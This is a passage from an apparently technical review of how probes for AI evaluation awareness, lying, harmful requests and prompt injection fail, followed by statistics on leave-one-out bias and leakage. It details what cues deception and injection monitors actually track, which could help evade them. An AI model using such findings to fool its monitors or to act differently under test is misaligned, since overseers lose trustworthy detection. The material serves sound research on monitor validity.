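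Another response is to match the training pairs more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. The paper argues that this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching does deal with length and topic, but some of the evaluation prompts refer explicitly to a benchmark or test. The probe could therefore have learned to detect such references, which a realistic safety test would leave out.

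### Truth and obedience

Lie detectors are a harder case, because it is less clear what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says in its default role as a helpful assistant. They tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. Several had been trained on data in which the model lied because it was instructed to, so the instructions predicted the label. Training models to be honest also makes true answers more likely than false ones and closer to what developers ask for. A probe could use any of these as a stand-in for truth.

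Von Klinski and colleagues wrote three sets of items in which truth conflicts with a possible confounder. The likelihood test gives the model a quiz whose scoring rule rewards wrong answers and whose earlier answers are mostly wrong, which makes a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. In the compliance test, the right answer breaks a formatting rule that the wrong answer follows. For instance, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

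They also collected 8,916 responses from three language models, half written as a plain assistant and half in the role of one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Scoring each response under the prompt that produced it makes the task too easy, because a probe can infer the label from the prompt alone. In the shared-persona test, the true and false answers therefore follow the same character prompt. The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

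| What the probe trained on | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
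| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
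| Facts plus forced-opposite questions (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On compliance, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance. The table has nine rows for these probes because one appears in two versions, and eight of the nine rows are below 0.5. The exception is the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", but it is hardly a success, because it ranked every false answer above every true one in the persona-belief test, and von Klinski and colleagues treat it as inverted.

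An AUC near 0 is stronger evidence of a confounder than one near 0.5. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would rank true and false answers randomly, scoring about 0.5. A probe that scores 0.032 almost always ranks false answers above true ones, so it must be responding to some difference between the two groups. The test was designed to make compliance the likely candidate.

The pattern is less uniform on other models. On Gemma 3 27B, seven of the nine rows for earlier probes were below 0.5 on compliance, but on Gemma 4 31B only four were. Probes that fail the compliance test also don't reliably fail other tests. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt had the worst compliance score on Llama, yet it scored 0.901 on the shared-persona test, where the true answer also goes against the system prompt. The model may represent obeying a rule about brackets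 differently from staying in character, even though both count as compliance.

Some probes did lose most of their accuracy under the shared persona. The one based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Half the answers in this test are text the model wouldn't have written under that prompt, but that alone doesn't explain the drop. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where half of them are also text the model wouldn't have written, the same probe scored 0.991.

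Their own probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, plus forced-opposite questions. In one of these questions, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and is far less likely than "No". A probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would therefore mislabel these items.

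The probe's scores of 1.000 on the three confounder tests mainly show that the training data worked as von Klinski and colleagues intended. The scores aren't entirely automatic, since the tests use different questions and formats, but they can't reveal a confounder that nobody thought of. The average of 0.976 on the shared-persona test is better evidence of generalisation, because the training data contain no such characters. But it isn't an independent check on confounding, since that test also sets truth against likelihood and compliance. The probe scored below this average in some cases, such as 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 when the character was a British wizard from the Harry Potter books.

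Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the statement's last token, also improved the original probe for true and false statements. This raised its shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898 but left compliance at 0.164. Adding forced-opposite questions to the chat version raised compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975. The added questions almost certainly fixed compliance, but most of the shared-persona gain came from the choice of token.

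Deception probes also give false alarms on honest text. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned behaviour in language models, describes tests of published probes on honest text that looks deceptive. The probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recited falsehoods, which contain untrue statements but aren't meant to mislead.

### Harm and phrasing

Probes for harmful requests are the most similar to the detector in the invented benchmark. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on last-layer activations at each prompt's last token. They used a support vector machine, another way of finding a dividing line, and got similar results with logistic regression. Each training set combined one collection of harmless prompts with one of malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a random fifth of the same data.

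They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, together with one of two collections of malicious prompts, and tested them on other datasets. Across seven language models, the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless collection not used in training. But they detected at most 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and one probe detected none in HarmBench. Labelling every prompt harmless would produce a similar pattern.

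These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Tests that hold out one dataset at a time and report AUC, which measures this ranking, find smaller drops in performance.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained each probe on one of two harmless collections and one of four malicious ones, then tested it on the cleaned prompts. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose again when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to break up their original phrasing, going from 20.6% to 96.0% for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

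The experiment shows that phrasing had a large effect, but two features of the design probably exaggerate it. The cleaned prompts were rewrites of prompts from the malicious collections used in training, so many may have been near-copies of training items with the opposite label. The recovery after rewording could also have come from the probes' tendency, seen in earlier tests, to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless. That tendency would produce correct answers on reworded harmless prompts whatever the probes had learned about phrasing. Rewording the harmful prompts in the same way would help to distinguish this tendency from an effect of phrasing.

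Other results also suggest that the probes relied on surface features. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data, so the original test didn't require an understanding of harm. Even probes on the first layer, before the model has done much processing, scored 94% to 98% on that data.

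When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the language models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmless and two malicious collections. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models contain the relevant information but the probes fail to use it.

A probe can still have learned more than wording even if misleading wording sharply reduces its accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, such as an outside source of information. On requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B probe fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, while that of a classifier based on word counts fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The activations therefore contained useful information that the word counts did not.

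In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved malicious-prompt probes by following the user's message with an instruction that asked the model to classify it. Naming the classes "A" and "B" raised the AUC on unseen datasets about as much as naming them "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin say explicitly that they don't claim the probe detects true harmfulness.

### Decorrelated training data as a remedy

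Devbunova's paired probe and von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite questions both add items in which the confounder no longer predicts the label. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested this remedy in more detail in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The negatives in the standard training data for injection probes come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

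Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tested the probes on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe was trained on these. The table gives the median share of each group wrongly flagged across six language models, on new tasks in applications that the training data covered.

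| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Standard plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Standard plus both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, so removing one shortcut left the other almost intact. The harmless instructions come closest here to an unforeseen confounder. False alarms on them fell considerably, which suggests that decorrelated data can help beyond the cases it covers. But even the probe trained on the best of these mixtures still flagged about a quarter of them.

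The remedy also has a drawback. At the default threshold, in applications outside the training data, the full version of the new probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe flagged 95%. The new probe was better at ranking these attacks above their clean counterparts, so part of the drop came from the threshold.

### Known and unknown confounders

If a controlled contrast moves a probe's score, the probe depends on whatever changed, which ordinary accuracy can't reveal. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let $T$ be the property of interest and $N$ a confounder, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

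$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Under $s_2$ every positive item scores at least 1 and every negative item at most $\alpha$, so both scores have an AUC of exactly 1. If $N$ changes while $T$ stays fixed, only $s_2$ changes.

Klein found the same thing in real probes. One group was trained to rate the service in restaurant reviews, on data in which opinions of the food and the service usually agreed. Among probes of one language model whose AUCs were statistically equivalent, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the training data had no such correlation, the most accurate probes' scores moved by 2% to 28% of the gap.

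If the score doesn't change, the probe doesn't depend on that one confounder, at least within the range of items tested. Klein notes that its sensitivity to unexamined confounders remains unknown. Even for known confounders, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no confounders and a binary label make 2,048 combinations, which is more than the number of items in most hand-built benchmarks.

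On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Its scores probably depended on something other than those three confounders, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified what it was.

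## What leave-one-out measures when items are independent

Leave-one-out suits small benchmarks because each round sets aside a single item and trains on all the others. It works best when the items are independent draws from one population. Fifty prompts would meet this condition if each came from a different, randomly chosen user. The score is then fair on average, but on any one benchmark it can be far from the released classifier's accuracy, and some common designs and measures can make it far too low.

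### The procedure

Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, a monograph on reading symbols from scanned maps, credits the method to a 1968 paper by Lachenbruch and Mickey, which Efron (1983) also recommends as a reference. For a benchmark of $n$ items it runs as follows:

1. Take item $i$ out of the benchmark.
2. Train a new classifier, $f_{-i}$, on the other $n-1$ items, using the same algorithm as for the final classifier.
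3. Let $f_{-i}$ classify item $i$, and record whether it is wrong.
4. Put item $i$ back and repeat with the next one, until every item has had a prediction.

The leave-one-out error is the share of wrong predictions,

$$\hat R_{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[f_{-i}(x_i)\neq y_i],$$

and the leave-one-out accuracy is 1 minus this. The developer then trains the classifier for release on all $n$ items. None of the $n$ temporary classifiers goes into use.

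Hjort calculates a separate error rate for each class and then combines the rates, which helps when the benchmark's mix of classes differs from the target population's. Suppose that in leave-one-out, a detector of harmful requests misses 4 of 25 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 6 of 25 harmless ones. Its error on the benchmark is 10 of 50, or 20%. If only 1% of real requests were harmful, the estimated error on real requests would be 0.01 × 16% + 0.99 × 24%, or 23.9%.

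For some methods, leave-one-out evaluation doesn't require training $n$ classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an item the most common label among the $k$ training items most similar to it. To get the leave-one-out prediction for an item, Hjort finds its $k+1$ nearest neighbours in the full benchmark and drops the item itself, which is always the nearest. For two classical methods that fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class, he derives formulas that correct the full classifier's calculations for the missing item.

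### Why the score is almost unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many random datasets equals the quantity it is meant to estimate. Let $R_m$ be the average true error of the classifiers that an algorithm produces from $m$ random items. When the items are independent draws from one population, item $i$ is as good as a new case for $f_{-i}$, because it had no part in training that classifier and comes from the same population. The chance that $f_{-i}$ gets it wrong is therefore $R_{n-1}$. The same is true of every other item, so

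$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{loo}}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\,[f_{-i}(X_i)\neq Y_i] = R_{n-1}.$$

The $n$ outcomes are not independent, since the temporary classifiers share most of their training items. This doesn't affect the result, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the quantities are correlated.

*Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) attributes the theorem to Luntz and Brailovsky (1969) and to Vapnik. Textbooks call leave-one-out "almost" unbiased because it evaluates classifiers trained on $n-1$ items instead of $n$. Training on fewer items usually makes the estimate a little pessimistic, as it does in ten-fold cross-validation.

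One study's figures show how little this matters except in tiny datasets. Dakna, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers*, trained classifiers to tell men from women by the peptides, or short protein fragments, in their urine. They fitted a curve to the error rate at different sizes of training set:

$$\text{error} \approx 0.02 + 1.052\,m^{-0.597},$$

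where $m$ is the number of samples from each sex. On this curve, training on 49 samples instead of 50 adds about 0.2 percentage points to the error. Training on 45, as ten-fold cross-validation would, adds about 1 point. With only 14 samples, losing one adds about 1.5 points.

The theorem applies only to the population the items came from. If the fifty prompts came from random users of one chatbot, the result does not extend to a different chatbot, or to the same one after its users change. The theorem also requires every item to be independent of the others, and this condition fails when the training set contains items related to the one being tested.

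An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single dataset. Hjort, summarising experiments by Efron and others, reports that the leave-one-out error is almost unbiased but rather variable. The bootstrap, an alternative, creates imitation datasets by drawing items from the original with replacement. A classifier trained on an imitation dataset usually has a lower error on that dataset than on the original. Adding the average difference to the final classifier's error on its own training items gives the bootstrap estimate. This estimate tends to be slightly optimistic, but it varies less than the leave-one-out estimate and is usually closer to the true error.

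### The method's error and the classifier's error

The theorem is about an average over training sets, but a company that releases a detector wants to know that detector's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, distinguish the true error of the classifier trained on the data at hand from the average true error of all the classifiers that the same method would produce from datasets of the same size. They show that, at least in one standard setting, cross-validation estimates the average better than it estimates the error of the classifier at hand.

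The proof concerns least-squares linear regression, where the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise. The fitted weights are then independent of the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The model's true error depends on the data only through the fitted weights, while the cross-validation score depends only on the features and the residuals. So once the features are fixed, the score carries no information about whether this model turned out better or worse than usual. The result covers leave-one-out as well as cross-validation with larger folds.

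Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets that have the same features but separately drawn outcomes. A researcher would learn as much about the model fitted to the first dataset by cross-validating on the second as by cross-validating on the first.

The distinction matters most when the number of features is large relative to the number of items. With few features and many items, the method produces nearly the same model from every dataset, so the two errors are almost equal. A probe trained on a few hundred prompts may have several thousand features. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires more items than features and doesn't deal with classification. But Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that also found only a weak relationship between cross-validation scores and the error of the fitted model.

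Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, make the same point as Younes, that analysts are really cross-validating the learning method. This is what a researcher comparing two methods wants. A separate test set is better for certifying one detector, if the developer can set one aside and doesn't retrain the detector afterwards.

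### How wide the interval should be

The detector that got 40 of 50 prompts right has an estimated accuracy of 80%. Suppose for the moment that the 50 outcomes are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The usual textbook interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which gives 69% to 91% at the 95% confidence level. This formula is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If the detector had got all 50 right, it would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval behaves better:

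$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For a detector that classifies 40 out of 50 items correctly, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 67% to 89%. Even with independent outcomes, the score is too imprecise to show whether the detector is wrong a third of the time or a ninth of the time.

The outcomes of leave-one-out aren't independent, so even this interval is usually too narrow. With 50 prompts, any two of the temporary classifiers have 48 of their 49 training prompts in common. If the benchmark happens to contain a few misleading prompts, nearly all the classifiers learn from them and tend to make the same kinds of mistake. When the average correlation between the outcomes for two items is $\rho$, the variance of the score is

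$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{loo}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome. The usual interval assumes that $\rho$ is zero. The factor in brackets has the same form as the one for siblings in the formula for effective sample size, but here the correlation comes from shared training data and exists even when no two items are related.

Bates and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 90 items and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the label. They used ten-fold cross-validation and a form of logistic regression that sets most weights to zero. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. An average correlation of 0.019 between the outcomes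 for different items is enough to produce that factor, because each outcome is correlated with 89 others.

The factor of 1.6 comes from that simulation and will differ elsewhere. If it applied to the detector, the textbook interval would widen from 69–91% to about 62–98%.

A developer can't simply measure the correlation and correct for it. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of the score's variance exists from a single run of cross-validation. They instead add an inner layer of cross-validation, which shows how much the score varies between subsets of the data, and use it to build intervals for the error of the fitted model. Cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely, but they had no comparable way to build intervals for it. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) provides intervals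 for average performance, using a fast version of the bootstrap that also works for measures such as AUC.

### A perfect score from fourteen samples

Dakna and colleagues had urine samples from 67 men and 67 women for training, and a blinded set of the same size for testing. They chose sex as the label because it is known almost with certainty, so label error could have little effect on the results. They trained support vector machines on 7, 20, 33 and 67 samples from each sex. The table compares the leave-one-out scores with results on the blinded samples. The last column gives the support vector machine figures from their comparison of several learning algorithms.

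| Training samples per sex | Leave-one-out accuracy | AUC on blinded samples | Accuracy on blinded samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0.715 | 55.3% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.786 | 59.8% |
| 33 | 84% | 0.900 | 68.0% |
| 67 | 94% | 0.937 | 83.6% |

The classifier trained on the smallest set had the best leave-one-out score, which was perfect, and the worst results on new people. At its chosen threshold, it was barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Its AUC was less poor, which suggests that the threshold was also badly placed.

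Dakna and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is biased for small samples and becomes reliable for large ones. By the theorem, leave-one-out has no such bias if the samples are independent and the procedure is correct, so the perfect score needs another explanation, possibly chance. Their fitted curve gives an average error of about 35% for classifiers trained on seven samples per sex. If the 14 outcomes were independent, a method with that error rate would get all of them right about once in 400 attempts. Correlation between the outcomes makes a perfect score more likely than that, but it would still be surprising.

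The other possible explanation is a flaw in the procedure. Before training, Dakna and colleagues reduced 1,216 peptides to those that differed between the sexes with a p-value below 0.05, without correcting for the number of comparisons. About 60 would pass by chance even if none really differed. They call the cross-validation "complete" but don't make clear whether they chose the peptides again in each round. If they chose them once, using all 14 samples, each held-out sample had already influenced which peptides the classifier could use (a later section covers this kind of leakage).

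The study also describes the results for the largest training set as quite similar in cross-validation and on the blinded samples, but this compares an accuracy of 94% with an AUC of 0.937, which are different measures. The accuracy on the blinded samples was about ten percentage points lower than the leave-one-out accuracy. The study is good evidence that leave-one-out scores from small studies need checking on new samples, but it doesn't show that leave-one-out itself is biased upwards.

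### Majority vote on a balanced benchmark

Leave-one-out can also give a score that is much too low. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe an extreme case that earlier authors had noticed. A dataset has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the classifier ignores the features and always predicts the most common label in its training set. It would be right half the time on new cases from a population with equal numbers of each. In leave-one-out, removing a positive leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative" and is wrong. Removing a negative makes it predict "positive", which is also wrong, so it scores 0%.

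This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the items are a random sample. A random sample of 100 items from the balanced population would contain exactly 50 positives only about 8% of the time, and the score would then be 0%. In all other samples the classifier would always predict the more common label and score above 50%, with an average of about 54.3%. The average over all samples is exactly 50%, as the theorem requires.

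The failure therefore comes from fixing the balance in advance. If exactly half of the items must be positive, the labels are not independent, because the last one can be worked out from the others. Many hand-built benchmarks are balanced by design, including the invented one of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The failure matters even though no sensible developer would release a majority-vote classifier, because a classifier that has learned almost nothing from its features behaves much like one.

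### AUC scores below chance

The problem is more widespread for AUC, which compares pairs of items. A test set of one item contains no pairs, so researchers usually pool the scores from all $n$ rounds and calculate a single AUC. Each score then comes from a different classifier, trained on a slightly different mix of labels. The theorem concerns an average of separate outcomes, one for each item, so it doesn't cover a pooled AUC.

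Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, work out the consequences. If a share $\mu$ of the $n$ items are positive and $y_i$ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, the share of positives left in the training set after removing item $i$ is

$$\mu_{-i} = \frac{n\mu - y_i}{n-1}.$$

The share of positive items in the training set is lower by $1/(n-1)$ when the held-out item is positive than when it is negative. With 25 harmful (positive) and 25 harmless prompts, the share is 24/49, or 0.490, when the held-out prompt is harmful, and 25/49, or 0.510, when it is harmless. A rule that ignores the prompt and outputs the negative of this share therefore scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one, which gives an AUC of 1 on any dataset. Outputting the share itself gives an AUC of 0.

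Ordinary classifiers tend to behave like the second rule. When the features provide little information, a classifier's scores stay close to the share of positives in its training set. Holding out a positive lowers that share, so held-out positives get slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. Austin and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets with 20 random features and labels unrelated to them, so a fair AUC would be 0.5. The datasets had 100 items for random forests and at least 250 for the other methods. Logistic regression with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, averaged an AUC of 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbours were affected much less, and both averaged 0.48.

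The strength of the penalty explains much of the drop in AUC. A strong penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so the score depends on little except the share of positives in the training set. Under the strongest penalties that Austin and colleagues tried, the AUC was 0, and under the weakest it averaged 0.48. This is relevant to probes, many of which are regularised logistic regressions. In the tests of lie detectors described earlier, an AUC near 0 was evidence that a probe had learned a confounder, because one fixed probe scored all the test items. A pooled leave-one-out AUC near 0 is not evidence of a confounder, because a classifier trained on pure noise can produce it.

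Accuracy suffers less often than AUC. A shift of 0.02 in a score changes the predicted class only when the score is very close to the threshold, but it can reverse the order of any two items with similar scores. Parker, Günter and Bedo also found this difference earlier, in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (2007). The bias was severe for error rates only in quite restricted situations, but could be much larger and more frequent for AUC when the data were hard to classify. In *Recent paper*, a discussion of the 2025 study among users of the statistics package Stan, one user replied that the bias is smaller for measures that grade predicted probabilities smoothly.

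### Rebalancing the training sets

In each round, Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also removing a randomly chosen training item whose label is the opposite of the held-out item's. With 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts, every classifier then trains on 24 of each, so the training set's balance no longer reveals the held-out label. On the random data, both the rule that outputs the share of negatives and the regularised logistic regression returned to an AUC of about 0.5. Training on one fewer item per round makes the estimate slightly more pessimistic, as smaller training sets usually do.

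Larger test sets can also solve the problem if each has exactly the same proportion of positives as the whole dataset. For a balanced benchmark, this can be done by leaving out one positive and one negative at a time. Leaving out five items at a time works when 20% of the items are positive, because each test set can contain exactly one positive. It doesn't work when 10% are positive, and the AUC on random data stayed below 0.45 in that case. Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend keeping the number of folds low enough that each fold can roughly match the overall mix of labels.

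The correction matters most when data are scarce and the signal is weak. Austin and colleagues drew 50 items from each of 49 public datasets and trained regularised logistic regressions on them. The median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. Ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0 on several datasets, while rebalancing never gave less than 0.4. Almost perfect classifiers scored about the same with both methods.

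For published medical models the difference was much smaller. The table gives the median AUCs from their repeat analyses.

| What the model predicts | Ordinary leave-one-out | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of immunotherapy for melanoma | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

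These models had learned real patterns, so their scores depended much less on the share of positives in the training set. The gains of 0.005 to 0.021 reflect fairer measurement and don't mean the models would predict any better for new patients. The bias can do more harm when developers use leave-one-out scores to choose a model, because it favours weaker regularisation.

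## How related items raise a leave-one-out score

Leave-one-out removes the scored item from the training set but keeps all the related items. In the invented benchmark, a detector classifying one prompt from the locked-things template has trained on the other seven with their correct labels, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new template. Baygin and colleagues point out the same problem in medical data, where removing one measurement may leave information about the same patient in the training set. Leave-one-out therefore tests a classifier on new patients only if each patient contributes a single measurement.

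### How many siblings stay in training

Random k-fold cross-validation has the same weakness in a slightly milder form, because siblings sometimes land in the same fold and leave the training set together. With $n$ items in $k$ equal folds, the chance that a particular sibling of the scored item is in training is

$$\frac{n-n/k}{n-1}\approx 1-\frac{1}{k}.$$

Leave-one-out is the case $k=n$, where the chance is exactly 1. The table gives the exposure for a benchmark of 200 items.

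| | Five-fold | Ten-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair: chance that the sibling is in training | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Family of eight: chance that at least one sibling is in training | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Family of eight: average number of siblings in training | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7 |

The choice of evaluation method matters most when related items come in pairs. In a family of eight, some siblings almost always stay in the training data whichever method the developer uses. Developers often choose more folds so that each classifier trains on more data, but this also makes it more likely that a test item's siblings are in the training data. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device* warns that k-fold and leave-one-out both put data from the same person in training and testing, so neither supports a claim about new people.

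### A formula for the inflation

A simple model shows how much siblings can add to the score. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on new families, $d$ the share of items that have siblings with the same label, and $m$ the chance that the classifier recognises a sibling and that this settles the answer. An item without siblings gets a correct prediction with probability $a$. An item with siblings gets one with probability $m+(1-m)a$, because the classifier either recognises a sibling or falls back on what it would do with a new family. The expected leave-one-out score is therefore

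$$(1-d)\,a+d\,[m+(1-m)\,a]=a+dm(1-a),$$

and the inflation is $dm(1-a)$.

Suppose the invented detector is right on 65% of prompts from new families. Of the 200 prompts, 160 have siblings, so $d=0.8$. If $m=0.9$, the expected score is $0.65+0.8\times0.9\times0.35$, or about 0.90. The team would report 90% accuracy, even though the detector is wrong on 35% of prompts from new families.

Siblings help only where the detector would otherwise have been wrong, and in this example they correct 72% of its errors. A detector with 95% accuracy on new families and the same $d$ and $m$ would have a leave-one-out score of 98.6%. The two detectors' leave-one-out scores differ by only about 8 percentage points, although their accuracies on new families differ by 30.

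The formula assumes that recognising a sibling always leads to the right answer, which requires correct labels. It also assumes that the classifier does as well on an item whose siblings it fails to recognise as on an item from a new family, and that recognition is unrelated to difficulty. For example, if the detector would have got 70% of the recognised prompts right without their siblings, instead of 65%, the inflation would be about 22 points instead of 25.

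The last assumption is that the score is meant to estimate accuracy on new families. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that cross-validation is unbiased, even with related items, if new cases are related to the training data in the same way as the held-out items. So 90% could be a fair estimate for a ninth filling of a known template.

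They also derive a general expression for the bias, which needs no assumption about how a classifier recognises siblings. For a yes-or-no classifier's error rate, it gives

$$\text{inflation}=2\,[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{cv}},y)-\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{new}},y_{\text{new}})],$$

provided that the mix of labels and the share of items flagged are the same in both settings. Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ the true label, and the covariance measures how closely they vary together. If the invented detector flags half of all prompts, the two covariances are 0.201 and 0.075, which again gives an inflation of 0.252. In practice, estimating the covariance for new cases requires either data from new families or a model of how the items are related.

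Some tasks concern known families. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series classification datasets. In one dataset, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a recording of airway pressure. A classifier can't identify a pig that wasn't in its training data, so a fair test uses new recordings of the same pigs. The original study was about whether such recordings could reveal bleeding, and a test of that would need new pigs.

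### How common and how recognisable siblings are

The share of items with close relatives is often large. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 35.2% of the test items in a benchmark of scanned documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Among specifications the figure is 82.2%, because organisations reuse templates. Leave-one-out on the whole collection would give even more items a relative in the training data, because it would also train on the other test items.

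The measured share depends on what counts as a family. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) compares ways of splitting 50,000 protein interactions into training and test sets. With a random split, 86% of test interactions had a nearly identical counterpart in training. Keeping each database entry on one side of the split reduced this only to 65%, because many related interactions were in different entries. Grouping proteins with similar sequences reduced it to 30%.

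Exact copies are the easiest siblings to recognise. Swelam and colleagues found that 17 of the UCR datasets have test items that also occur in the training set. In one of these, PowerCons, 37% of the test items are copies. Removing the copies from the training sets lowered a standard classifier's accuracy on several datasets. If a classifier gets 65% of new items right and recognises every copy in PowerCons, the formula gives a score of about 0.78 (with $a=0.65$, $d=0.37$ and $m=1$), provided that each copy has the same label in both sets.

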